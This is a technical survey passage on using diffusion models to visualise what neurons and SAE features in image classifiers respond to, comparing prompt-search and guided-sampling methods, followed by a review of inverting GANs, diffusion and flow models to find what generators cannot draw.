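There are two main ways to visualise another network with a diffusion model. One is to search for a prompt whose images activate the chosen unit. The other is to steer the denoising with the unit's gradient, without using text. In both cases the diffusion model only supplies the images, whereas *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside a diffusion model.

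### Optimising a soft prompt

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, optimised a soft prompt, which is a list of vectors that take the place of words but need not match any real ones. Let G(z, t) be the image that the diffusion model makes from noise z and soft prompt t. To visualise class c, their method, DiffExplainer, minimises

average over z of −log p_c(G(z, t))

where p_c is the classifier's probability for the class. For a hidden unit, it maximises the unit's average activation instead. The gradient has to pass through every denoising step, so they used a faster type of diffusion model that needs fewer than ten.

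The method draws new noise at every update, so the prompt produces a distribution of images that a researcher can sample as often as needed. With fixed noise, the prompt adapts to that one starting point and no longer produces varied images. Fixing some words of the prompt can narrow the search. For example, starting the prompt with "A texture of" produces textures that raise the class's probability.

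Pennisi and colleagues compared DiffExplainer with DGN-AM on CaffeNet. For "bee", DGN-AM generated bees, while DiffExplainer generated flowers with no bee. DiffExplainer also generated dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled", and the US flag for "flagpole". They argue that DGN-AM hides such biases because its generator mostly reproduces what it was trained on. The images show that flowers are enough for CaffeNet to predict "bee", but not that flowers affect the prediction more than bees do. The loss is close to zero once the classifier is confident, so nothing then pushes the prompt from flowers towards bees.

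They also automated the search for spurious features, using 90 classes from Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people labelled each class's five most important features as core (part of the object) or spurious. For each feature, they generated ten images, measured how much of the picture the object occupied, and called the feature spurious if the object occupied too little. For animals, the method agreed with the human labels more than 80% of the time when a class's five features were all core or all spurious. In mixed classes, agreement fell to about 50%, roughly what guessing would give. Pennisi and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which people based on heatmaps and distorted images, but only mixed classes require the method to distinguish core from spurious features within a class. They acknowledge that some starting points lead to poor local optima and unclear images.

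### DEXTER: searching for real words

A soft prompt cannot be read. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restricted the search to actual words, which makes the prompt itself an explanation. Each update works as follows:

1. Take a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___", and put one learnable vector in front of it.
2. Give both to BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, which scores every word in its vocabulary for each blank.
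3. Choose a word for each blank with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest, but has a smooth approximation through which gradients can pass.
4. Look up the chosen words in the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and generate an image in four denoising steps.
5. Run the classifier on the image, compute the loss, and update the learnable vector. All the networks stay fixed.

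The loss has two parts:

L = Σ_k l(n_k) − Σ_i log s_i(y_i)

In the first part, n_k is the response of target unit k, and l(n_k) is −n_k for a hidden unit or −log n_k for a class probability. Carnemolla and colleagues found that the gradient from this part was too weak by the time it reached the learnable vector. The second part gives the vector a more direct signal. Here y_i is the best word found so far for blank i, and s_i(y_i) is the probability that BERT gives it. A new word replaces y_i only if its average loss across all its appearances is lower than the lowest recorded so far. This makes a word less likely to be chosen because of one lucky image.

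To test the design, they generated 100 images from each final prompt and counted how many a robust ResNet-50 assigned to the intended class. The table gives averages for 15 classes whose five most important features are all spurious and 15 whose top five are all core.

| Prompt | Spurious | Core | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
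| DEXTER, several words, first part of the loss only | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| DEXTER, one word, full loss | 34.0 | 53.9 | 43.9 |
| DEXTER, several words, full loss | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

The second part of the loss is essential. However, for classes with core features, DEXTER barely improves on using the class name as the prompt. It helps mainly with classes where the classifier relies on the object's surroundings, which are also the classes where an explanation is most useful.

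### Finding biases with DEXTER

The clearest results come from Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. For a classifier trained on it, DEXTER found eight words, none of which names a bird: "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. For a blonde-hair classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with few blonde men, it found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

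Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to correct the bias, which, unlike finding the words, required training data. They used CLIP to compare each training photograph with the words for each class and find photographs that went against the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on land. They then trained a new classifier to do well on the group with the highest error. Accuracy on the worst group was 90.5% for Waterbirds and 91.3% for CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% after ordinary training. Using the true group labels gave 89.9% and 90.0%.

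DEXTER can also write a report on a classifier. It generates 50 images that the classifier assigns to a given class. A vision-language model captions the images, and a second copy of that model summarises the captions and judges whether the class is biased. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on two classifiers that distinguished people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on data in which men were overrepresented among the younger people and women among the older, and the other was trained on balanced data.

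The reports described both of the first classifier's classes as biased and neither of the second's. However, the report on the first classifier's younger class put skin tone and idealised facial features ahead of the planted bias, an excess of men. Participants rated the reports on the biased classifier 4.20 and 4.10 out of 5. They had already been told about the bias, so the ratings show that the reports contained the right answer, but not that a reader could have picked it out from the other suggestions.

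To check whether DEXTER's explanations were invented, the researchers took visual cues from its reports on 30 ImageNet classes and added them to a prompt containing the class name. The share of images that the classifier recognised rose from 64.7% to 81.1%, with increases for 20 classes and decreases for three. However, a cue can also raise recognition by clarifying the class name for Stable Diffusion, which weakens the result as evidence for the explanations. Mentioning ice hockey raised the score for "puck" from 0 to 79, but this may only be because it made Stable Diffusion draw a hockey puck.

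### What a prompt cannot express

A unit might respond to a visual feature that has no name, such as a particular curve or a mixture of textures, and there may be no short phrase that reliably makes a diffusion model draw it. In a study with 100 participants, Carnemolla and colleagues found that DEXTER's images matched the classifier's focus better in meaning and context, while DiffExplainer's matched it better in shape, colour and texture. One would expect this if real words convey concepts well but lose visual detail that a soft prompt can keep.

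Zhou and colleagues state the objection mathematically. Each prompt defines a distribution of images, and the distribution that best represents a feature may not be among them. They prove that when it is not, searching only over prompts necessarily gives a worse representation of the feature, but the theorem does not show how much worse it is in practice.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on one SAE feature, which seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer, which uses soft prompts, reached 16.5, so DEXTER's restriction to real words was probably the main obstacle. Zhou and colleagues criticise DiffExplainer because its images often show something unrelated to the feature's dataset examples.

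Zhou and colleagues generated images to activate an SAE feature, with an added reward for matching a description of a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18, but the images changed completely as the text reward became dominant. A strong activation therefore leaves much of the image undetermined, and a text prompt can determine the rest.

An intermediate approach, *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023), keeps the text but gives it less control. It backpropagates through the whole denoising process to optimise the starting noise and separate text vectors for each step. Four neurons that all seemed to respond to water responded most strongly to different kinds of it, and each responded only weakly to the images made for the others. Augustin and colleagues also edited real photographs to change one neuron's activation while keeping the main object nearly the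 same. For a neuron linked to "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed the sand. These edits greatly changed the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab", although the crab itself barely changed.

### The closest distribution to natural images

The method of Zhou and colleagues, EnergyDPS (energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling), uses no text. It starts from a different question: which distribution of images q stays closest to the distribution of natural images p, while giving the feature an average activation of at least m? They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

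KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x))

The sum runs over all images. It is zero if q equals p and grows as q gives more probability to images that are rare in nature.

Let s(x) be the feature's activation. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add a multiplier for each constraint, β for the average activation and λ for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1:

Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x)) − β(Σ q(x)s(x) − m) + λ(Σ q(x) − 1)

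Setting the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero gives

log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − βs(x) + λ = 0

so q(x) is proportional to p(x)exp(βs(x)). Dividing by the total, Z, makes the probabilities add up to 1:

q(x) = p(x)exp(βs(x))/Z, where Z = Σ p(x)exp(βs(x))

The KL divergence is strictly convex, so this is the only solution. The average activation rises with β, so it is easy to find the β that gives a required m. If natural images already reach m on average, β is zero and the distribution of natural images is unchanged.

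Suppose there are only three images, with natural probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and activations of 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.90, 0.09 × e ≈ 0.245 and 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.201, so Z is about 1.346. The table compares several values of β with plain maximisation and with a threshold that keeps every image whose activation is above 0.5.

| | Natural | β = 1 | β = 1.39 | β = 2 | Threshold | Maximisation |
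|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (activation 0) | 0.90 | 0.669 | 0.474 | 0.161 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2 (activation 1) | 0.09 | 0.182 | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Image 3 (activation 3) | 0.01 | 0.149 | 0.337 | 0.720 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Average activation | 0.12 | 0.63 | 1.20 | 2.28 | 1.20 | 3 |
| KL divergence from natural | 0 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.61 |

Plain maximisation keeps only the third image, however rare it is. The threshold and β = 1.39 give the same average activation, but the threshold produces a distribution more than twice as far from the natural one. However, nearly half of the samples at β = 1.39 are the first image, which does not activate the feature at all. Constraining only the average activation allows this, so β must be fairly large before most samples show the feature.

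### One best image or many typical ones

The argument against maximisation is that the best image can look unlike nearly all the images it is supposed to represent. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, each with variance 1. The most probable point is the centre, but almost all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. With 100 dimensions, fewer than one sample in a million lies within half that distance. Similarly, if pixels followed a Gaussian distribution around mid-grey, the most probable image would be uniformly grey, but samples would almost never look like it.

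Regularisers do not remove the problem, because a penalty acts as a prior, as the norm penalty does in the PPGN formula. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) still gives a single most probable image, which depends on both the feature and the regulariser.

A single maximally activating image can miss part of what a feature responds to. Zhou and colleagues examined a feature that responds to tennis scenes. Samples with low activations showed green surfaces with court-like lines and usually no clear ball. As the activation rose, a ball became prominent and the surroundings varied more, so the strongest images alone would suggest that the feature detects balls.

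Sampling also has a drawback, because the formula never changes the relative odds of two images with the same activation. If a feature responded only to the ball, but most natural images with a ball also showed a court, the samples would usually show a court too. Maximisation favours adding the court only if it raises the activation. *Feature Visualization* gives this as its main argument for optimising images. Maximisation is therefore better for finding what drives a feature, while sampling is better for showing the range of natural-looking images in which it is active.

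### Biases of top-K search

Searching a dataset for the K images with the highest activations avoids unnatural images, but Zhou and colleagues criticise it on three grounds. Two of these, mentioned earlier, concern thresholds. One is boundary bias, which means that many of the selected images barely exceed the threshold. In the three-image example, the weakly activating second image makes up 90% of the selection. The other is instability, since moving the threshold from just below 1 to just above it leaves only the third image.

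If activations follow a standard normal distribution and the threshold is at least zero, a given small rise in average activation provably changes the selection at least three times as much with a threshold as with the exponential formula. The gap widens as the threshold rises.

Their third criticism is that a dataset is finite. Weighting its images by exp(βs(x)) does not help at large β, because the few strongest images receive nearly all the weight and appear repeatedly. This seems the most serious objection to search as researchers usually practise it. The top four images in ImageNet may be only slightly stronger than the fifth, but they are the strongest available, so calling them "barely activating" is misleading.

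Zhou and colleagues tested the first two criticisms in a toy experiment. The "images" were points in a plane, drawn from four equal Gaussian clusters, and the activation depended only on a point's direction from the centre. They adjusted the threshold (hard constraint) and the exponential formula (soft constraint) so that both gave the same average activation. Each cell below gives the hard result, then the soft one.

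| Average activation | Share just above the threshold | Distance from the original distribution | Change when the average rises by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03%, 1.01% | 0.203, 0.150 | 0.017, 0.013 |
| 6 | 1.40%, 1.04% | 0.418, 0.314 | 0.032, 0.015 |
| 7 | 1.86%, 0.83% | 0.620, 0.510 | 0.035, 0.019 |

The first measure is the share of points above the threshold that exceed it by less than 0.05. The other two use total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The soft constraint did better throughout, but boundary bias was small for both.

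In a second toy experiment comparing ways of generating the points, EnergyDPS stayed closest to the original distribution. The comparison heavily favoured EnergyDPS because it had the exact gradient of that distribution's log-density, while the regulariser used for maximisation only rewarded points for being high on the vertical axis.

### Guiding the denoising

Nobody can list all natural images and reweight them, so EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model to approximate p. It generates an image as follows:

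1. Start from random noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image x̂₀ from the current noisy image x_i.
3. Take an ordinary denoising step, which also adds a little fresh noise.
4. Compute the gradient of s(x̂₀) with respect to x_i, multiply it by β and a step size, and add it to the result.
5. Return to step 2 until no noise remains.

Like a PPGN, guided diffusion sampling combines a gradient towards the target with a learned pull towards natural images, but its noise is large enough to make the samples differ from one another.

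The procedure only approximates the formula. Exact guidance would average exp(βs(x)) over all the clean images that a noisy image could become, but EnergyDPS uses a single estimate of the clean image. If a noisy image could still become either a heart or a circle, the estimate may be a blend that hardly activates a heart feature. Another network could learn the exact correction, but it would have to be retrained for every feature and every β. Zhou and colleagues also depart from the formula by switching the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a chosen cap.

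### Results on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, using features from an SAE variant. They tuned each method to reach similar activations on 100 features. Four people and two AI models then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made the images. QualiCLIP is an automatic measure of image quality. The human column shows the average of the four people's scores.

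| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | Humans | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 96 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest score, but the human raters disagreed widely about MACO, and their average scores for it ranged from 1.02 to 2.77. The MACO baseline may not represent the original method fairly, because Zhou and colleagues describe MACO as optimising pixels directly, whereas the original changes only the phases of an image's waves. Like realism scores, the ratings do not measure whether the images show what the feature detects.

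EnergyDPS also produced clearer concepts for SAE features than for single neurons. GPT-5.4 rated images for 100 random SAE features 2.90 on average, and 74% of them passed a threshold of 2.5. For 100 random neurons, the average was 2.24 and 28% passed. These results support using SAE features as targets, but they come from one AI rater and one vision model.

The images depend on what the diffusion model learned. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but a second quality measure hardly changed (6.78 against 6.74). An unsuitable prior can therefore have almost no effect on an automatic quality score.

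Strong guidance can also take the samples far from natural images. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, unguided samples had an average activation of about 0.001. Zhou and colleagues measured how far guided samples were from unguided ones, using a score that was 0.32 between two unguided sets. The score rose to 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2 and to 64.7 at 16.2, the level used in the main comparison. Even the closest distribution that activates a feature this strongly may be far from the images the network normally receives.

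## Finding the latent code of a given image

Inversion searches for the latent code whose generated image is closest to a given image. People usually invert photographs to edit them, but inversion also tests the generator, because anything missing from the best reconstruction may be something the generator cannot produce. Most of the evidence comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs).

Let x be the target image, z the code and ℓ a measure of the distance between two images. The problem is to find the z that minimises ℓ(G(z), x). Backpropagating into z gives the update

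z ← z − ε · ∂ℓ(G(z), x)/∂z

This is activation maximisation through a generator with a different objective.

The two-pixel generator G(h) = (h, h) shows what the leftover error means. Suppose the target is (1, 0). The squared distance is (h − 1)² + h², and its gradient is 4h − 2. With a step size of 0.1, a search that starts at h = 0 moves to 0.2, then to 0.32, and settles at 0.5. The best reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.707 from the target. This generator can match the average brightness of any target, but it always gives both pixels the same value, so the leftover error, (0.5, −0.5), is the contrast between the target's two pixels.

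Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, trained GANs on about 50,000 photographs of shoes and then inverted held-out photographs. The reconstruction of a pair of red shoes with laces had no laces. The GAN's random samples had looked quite realistic and would have given nobody a reason to check for missing laces.

### Pixel and perceptual losses

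The simplest choice for ℓ is the mean squared difference between pixels. A perceptual loss compares the images' activations in a trained classifier, as Dosovitskiy and Brox's feature loss does. *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) compared the two on a StyleGAN trained on faces. The pixel loss alone reproduced the general colours but smoothed away detail, and it pulled reconstructions of cars and paintings towards the average face. The paper's final loss added the pixel loss to a perceptual loss from four layers of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier.

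Creswell and Bharath used only a pixel loss, for two reasons. First, a classifier trained on photographs may work poorly on other images, such as handwritten characters. Second, if the aim is to learn about the generator, the classifier adds information that doesn't come from the generator. The reconstruction could lack a detail that the generator can produce, because the classifier does not respond to it.

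They also penalised improbable codes by subtracting β log P(z) from the loss, where P is the distribution from which the generator's codes are normally drawn and β is 0.01. The penalty did not always bring the reconstruction closer to the target, but it helped ensure that the reconstruction looked like a shoe.

### When the search gets stuck

A leftover error can also come from the search. Suppose a generator produces images G(h) = (2h², h). It can produce the target (2, 1) exactly, with h = 1. But gradient descent from any starting point below about −0.15 ends at h = −0.85, a local minimum whose image is (1.46, −0.85), with an error of 1.93. A researcher who tried only one such starting point might wrongly conclude that the generator cannot produce the target.

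Real generators have many such minima. Researchers deal with them in several ways:

- **Restarts.** They run the search from several random codes and keep the best result. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, a survey, warn that a stable reconstruction may require a prohibitive number of starts.
- **Resampling.** *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) replaces individual numbers in the code with new random ones during the search, if they seem to be stuck.
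- **Other optimisers.** The survey reports that CMA, a method that needs no gradient, did best on difficult images such as cars.
- **An encoder.** A second network learns to predict the code from the image.

An encoder can learn from generated images, since their codes are known. Chai, Wulff and Isola (2021), in *Using Latent Space Regression to Analyze and Leverage Compositionality in GANs*, trained one by drawing a random code z, generating x = G(z) and minimising

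‖x − G(E(x))‖² + L_p(x, G(E(x))) + L_z(z, E(x))

where E is the encoder, L_p is a perceptual loss and L_z measures the error in the code itself. The encoder needs a single forward pass, whereas optimisation can take more than a minute per image, but its reconstructions are less accurate. Many methods therefore use the encoder for a first guess and then optimise from there. Creswell and Bharath object to encoders in diagnostic work because an encoder can overfit, and its mistakes then look like the generator's. Optimising afterwards weakens this objection but does not remove it, because a poor first guess can still lead to a poor local minimum.

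The best way to check the search is to invert images that the generator made. An exact code exists for each image, so any remaining error must come from the search.

### The larger latent spaces of StyleGAN

StyleGAN has more than one latent code that a search can change. Its eight-layer mapping network turns the random code z, a list of 512 numbers, into another list of 512 numbers called w. The generator then feeds the same w to each of its 18 layers. Inversion can search for z, for w (the space W), or for a separate w for each layer (the space W+), which gives 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers.

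W+ contains all of W, since its 18 lists may be equal, so the best reconstruction in W+ is at least as good as the best in W. But ordinary sampling gives every layer the same w, so the generator never receives most of the inputs in W+. In the two-pixel example, if one layer draws the first pixel and another draws the second, giving each layer its own h lets the generator draw every image exactly, including (1, 0). The error for (1, 0) then falls from 0.707 to zero, so it no longer reveals that the original generator cannot draw contrast.

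Abdal and colleagues found that searching W did not give reasonable results, while searching W+ gave a close likeness of a photograph of Barack Obama. Surprisingly, the face model also reproduced cats, dogs, cars and paintings. The table compares the five categories in their set of 25 images, using the better of two starting points for each.

| Category | Final loss relative to faces | Distance from the average face's code |
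|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.0 | 31 |
| Cats | 2.4 | 71 |
| Dogs | 2.7 | 75 |
| Cars | 4.1 | 83 |
| Paintings | 11.2 | 105 |

When Abdal and colleagues blended the codes of two images from different categories, the contours of a human face appeared in the intermediate images, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had learned about cars. They suggest that the early layers still produce something like a face and the later layers cover it. In a second experiment, they combined one image's codes for the first nine layers with another image's codes for the last nine. This transferred colours and textures but lost the structure of non-face images. The later layers must therefore have been producing much of that structure, which fits the explanation.

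Training still matters in W+, because a network with random weights gave poor reconstructions. The later layers have evidently learned edges and textures that are useful for many kinds of image. When Abdal and colleagues erased the nose from a photograph, the reconstruction did not fill it in. A search restricted to the generator's normal outputs should have produced a complete face.

Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, report that codes for images outside the training domain are unstable, which is another sign that such codes are abnormal. A small change to the code badly distorts the image. To fix this, they transform the codes to follow a Gaussian distribution, then penalise improbable ones.

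*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, avoids W+ because it can fit images that "should have no latent representation". Its search stays in W and works as follows:

1. Start from the average w of 10,000 random codes.
2. At each step, add random noise to w before generating the image, so that the search explores more widely. The noise shrinks to zero over the first 750 steps.
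3. Update w to reduce a perceptual loss, for 1,000 steps in total.

The procedure also optimises StyleGAN2's random noise inputs, which control fine details such as hair. Without a further penalty, the optimised noise ended up containing a copy of the target.

The procedure recovered StyleGAN2's own images almost perfectly, but its reconstructions of training photographs differed clearly from the originals. It often failed to reproduce images generated by the original StyleGAN, especially their backgrounds, even though each has a matching code. StyleGAN2 was easier to invert because its training includes a penalty that makes the image change more evenly as the code changes. How well the search works as a test therefore depends on the generator.

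Some methods also change the generator's weights. *Near Perfect GAN Inversion* (2022) adjusts the generator locally, near the latent code, until it can reproduce the photograph.

| What the search changes | Numbers to find | What an exact reconstruction shows |
|---|---|---|
| z | 512 | The generator can draw the image |
| w | 512 | The same, provided the mapping network can produce that w |
| A separate w per layer | 9,216 | The layers can draw the image from inputs they never normally receive |
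| The weights as well | Up to about 30 million | A modified generator can draw the image |

### Layer inversion

In a larger search space, success shows less about the generator, but failure shows more. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, built a method on this fact. They split the generator into early layers g₁ to g_n and a remainder G_f:

G(z) = G_f(g_n(… g₁(z)))

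Layer inversion searches for activations r, rather than a latent code z, that make G_f(r) match the photograph. G_f can produce every image that the whole generator G can, because the early layers turn each z into some r. So if no r makes G_f produce the photograph, no z can make G produce it either.

Suppose the early layer turns h into the pair (h, h), and the later layer turns any pair (r1, r2) into the three-pixel image (r1, r2, r2). The later layer cannot produce (0, 1, 0), since the closest it can get is (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the whole generator cannot produce it either. The later layer can produce (1, 0, 0), but the whole generator cannot, because it only produces images with three equal pixels. Layer inversion would miss this second omission, so it can prove that the generator cannot produce an image, but not that it can.

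Bau and colleagues first train an encoder one layer at a time, so that each part learns to undo one layer of the generator. The encoder gives a first guess, z₀. They then let the search add a small correction δ_i to the output of each early layer:

r = δ_n + g_n(… δ₂ + g₂(δ₁ + g₁(z₀)))

The search minimises the distance between G_f(r) and the photograph plus the sum of the squared corrections. The second term keeps r close to activations that the early layers could produce.

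They tested the method on 100 images made by a 15-layer Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches. Gradient descent on z failed to recover these images, although earlier work had inverted five-layer GANs that way. Starting from their encoder's guess helped, but the remaining error was too large to tell whether the generator was limited or the search had failed. Layer inversion recovered the images with an accuracy above 99%, so large errors on real photographs are unlikely to come from the search. This check is imperfect because the encoder was trained only on generated images. Its first guess may be much worse for a photograph, and the penalty then discourages the search from moving far enough to correct it.

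In the reconstructions of church photographs, large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence disappeared. The generator drew the scene without them instead of drawing them badly, so looking at its samples does not reveal the problem. The bedroom version of the GAN turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

Bau and colleagues also measured omissions across whole sets of images. A segmentation network labelled every pixel of 10,000 generated images and 10,000 photographs with one of 336 object classes. The Fréchet segmentation distance compares the areas that the objects cover. With one class, it would be

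(μ_g − μ_t)² + (σ_g − σ_t)²

where μ is the average area, σ is its standard deviation, and g and t stand for the generated images and the training photographs. The full version also compares how the areas of different objects vary together. The results for bedrooms were:

| Images compared with training photographs | Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
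| A second sample of real photographs | 5.57 |

StyleGAN comes much closer than the older GANs, but it still draws too few doors, wardrobes and people. These statistics don't show whether a generator draws an object rarely or cannot draw it at all, so they are most useful for choosing which photographs to invert. It remained unclear why a GAN leaves out people, who are more common in the church photographs than some objects it does draw.

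### Whether the generator manifold contains the training images

A common assumption is that a good GAN's manifold passes through or very near its training images and stays far from other images. In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss (2024) tested this by inverting several GANs that score very well on FID, including StyleGAN-XL. They searched for the random code z because it defines what the generator actually produces.

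The reconstruction error was about ten times larger for training images than for generated ones. Reconstructions of training photographs of birds were realistic but showed different birds. A StyleGAN-XL trained only on blue herons reconstructed many photographs of sports cars about as well as photographs of herons. It kept the background and overall layout but removed the car. It did even better on images of a single colour, and sometimes on photographs of house numbers.

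The reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether an image is of the kind the generator was trained on. Friedman and Weiss tried to classify images by training one GAN per class and choosing the class whose GAN gave the smallest error. This usually did worse than looking up the most similar training image. Using the error to detect images from outside the training set was worse than chance for most of the GANs. A perceptual distance gave similarly poor results.

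A search that got stuck could produce the same pattern. To guard against this, Friedman and Weiss generated about 500 images for each target, started from the code of the closest one, ran 500 to 750 steps, and repeated this about four times. With these settings they could usually recover images the GAN had made. StyleGAN2's developers used a different search in W and found the same contrast between generated images and training photographs. Bau and colleagues found missing objects even when they searched a larger space. It is hard to see why all three searches would succeed on generated images but get stuck on photographs.

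The control is still imperfect because the generated targets come from random codes, as do the 500 candidate starts. A good start is therefore more likely for them than for a photograph whose code, if it has one, is unusual. Abdal and colleagues also showed that a search can lose detail even when an exact match exists. They inverted an image, inverted the reconstruction, and continued for seven rounds. From the second round on, the generator could certainly produce the target, but each round lost a little more detail. This loss was gradual, whereas Friedman and Weiss got a different bird after a single inversion. Search errors probably explain part of the tenfold gap, but not most of it.

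Another possibility is that the manifold passes equally close to herons and cars, but far more of it lies near herons. To test this, Friedman and Weiss added a little Gaussian noise to each GAN's images, which let them estimate the probability density that the GAN gives to any image. The heron generator gave a higher density to house numbers than to new photographs of herons. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, StyleGAN-XL had a better FID than the diffusion model DDPM++ (1.88 against 2.92) but a much lower average log-likelihood (−7.27 against −2.99). Friedman and Weiss acknowledge that Gaussian noise may be too simple an assumption, so the exact values are less reliable than comparisons between images under the same GAN.

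### Running a diffusion or flow model backwards

Many current image generators are diffusion models or flow models. A flow model learns a velocity v(x, t), which specifies how the image x should change at time t as it turns from noise into a picture. If the generation process adds no further noise, the starting noise determines the image for a given prompt, so it serves as the latent code. Running the process backwards from the image is one way to find this noise.

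A generation step of size s computes x_new = x + s · v(x, t). Undoing the step exactly requires the velocity at x, but x is unknown. DDIM inversion, the standard method for diffusion models, instead uses the network's prediction at x_new, assuming that predictions hardly change between neighbouring steps. If v(x, t) = x and s = 0.5, for example, the forward step takes 1 to 1.5, but the backward step takes 1.5 to 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 instead of 1.

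Repeating the calculation with the latest estimate reduces the error. Using the velocity at 0.75 gives 1.125, and the next two rounds give 0.938 and 1.031, approaching the true value of 1. ReNoise repeats the calculation in this way, which requires running the network several times per step. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) avoids the repetition by estimating each step's error from the previous step's error, and *DeepInv* (2026) trains a network to do the inversion.

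Flow models can be harder to invert than diffusion models. *Delta Rectified Flow Sampling for Text-to-Image Editing* (2025) measured a much larger reconstruction error for Stable Diffusion 3, a flow model, than for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older diffusion model. *SlerpFlow* (Duan, Shu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the error to taking straight steps along a curved path. For example, a sideways step of 0.5 from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) increases the vector's length from 1 to 1.118, while a pure rotation would keep it at 1. Their method updates the length and direction separately.

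The table shows their results for FLUX, a large text-to-image flow model, without a text prompt. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is −10 · log₁₀ of the mean squared error when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the PSNR as an approximate pixel error, in percent of the full range.

| Method | PSNR | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 11.10 | 28% |
| RF-Solver | 16.97 | 14% |
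| FireFlow | 20.19 | 10% |
| SlerpFlow | 20.73 | 9% |

Every row uses the same FLUX model, so most of the error from plain steps is numerical and doesn't reflect a limit on what FLUX can generate.

### Optimising the starting noise

The alternative is to treat the starting noise like a GAN's code and backpropagate into it. Jia, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Unlocking Few-Step Diffusion for Faithful Previews*, did this with samplers that take only three or four steps, which otherwise produce blurry images. The targets were images that the same models made from the same starting noise in 20 to 1,000 steps. For four diffusion models, 200 updates of the noise raised the average PSNR from 14.6–17.0 to 37.4–40.0, an error of little more than 1% per pixel. For FLUX, 2,560 updates raised it from 14.5 to 37.5, although this test used only four images.

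These results show that the search works, but not that the models can produce any given photograph, because every target image came from a model. The noise was also unconstrained. In the four diffusion models, it has as many values as the image, so the search can find inputs that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, as it can in W+.

Backpropagating through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory. *SONIC* (2025), a method for filling in missing parts of an image, treats the path from noise to image as a straight line, so the gradient does not have to pass through the network. *Retrieval-Augmented Initialization with Dual-Guided Inversion for Flow-Based Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026) uses retrieval to provide a better starting point, much as an encoder does for a GAN.

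### When every image has a code

An exactly invertible generator has a code for every image, so the leftover error is always zero and the test has to check how probable the code is instead. Suppose a generator turns the code (z1, z2) into the image (z1 + 0.1 · z2, z1 − 0.1 · z2), where both numbers come from a standard normal distribution. Its images nearly always have two similar pixels, like those of the generator (h, h). That generator could only approximate the image (1, 0), with an error of 0.707. This one can draw it exactly, but only with the code (0.5, 5), and a standard normal variable is 5 or more away from zero less than once in a million draws.

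The same idea applies to whole collections of images. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) points out that, for an invertible flow model, the codes of real images are as far from true random noise as the real images are from the generated ones. An invertible map pairs each image with one code, so distance measures such as the KL divergence are the same for codes and images.

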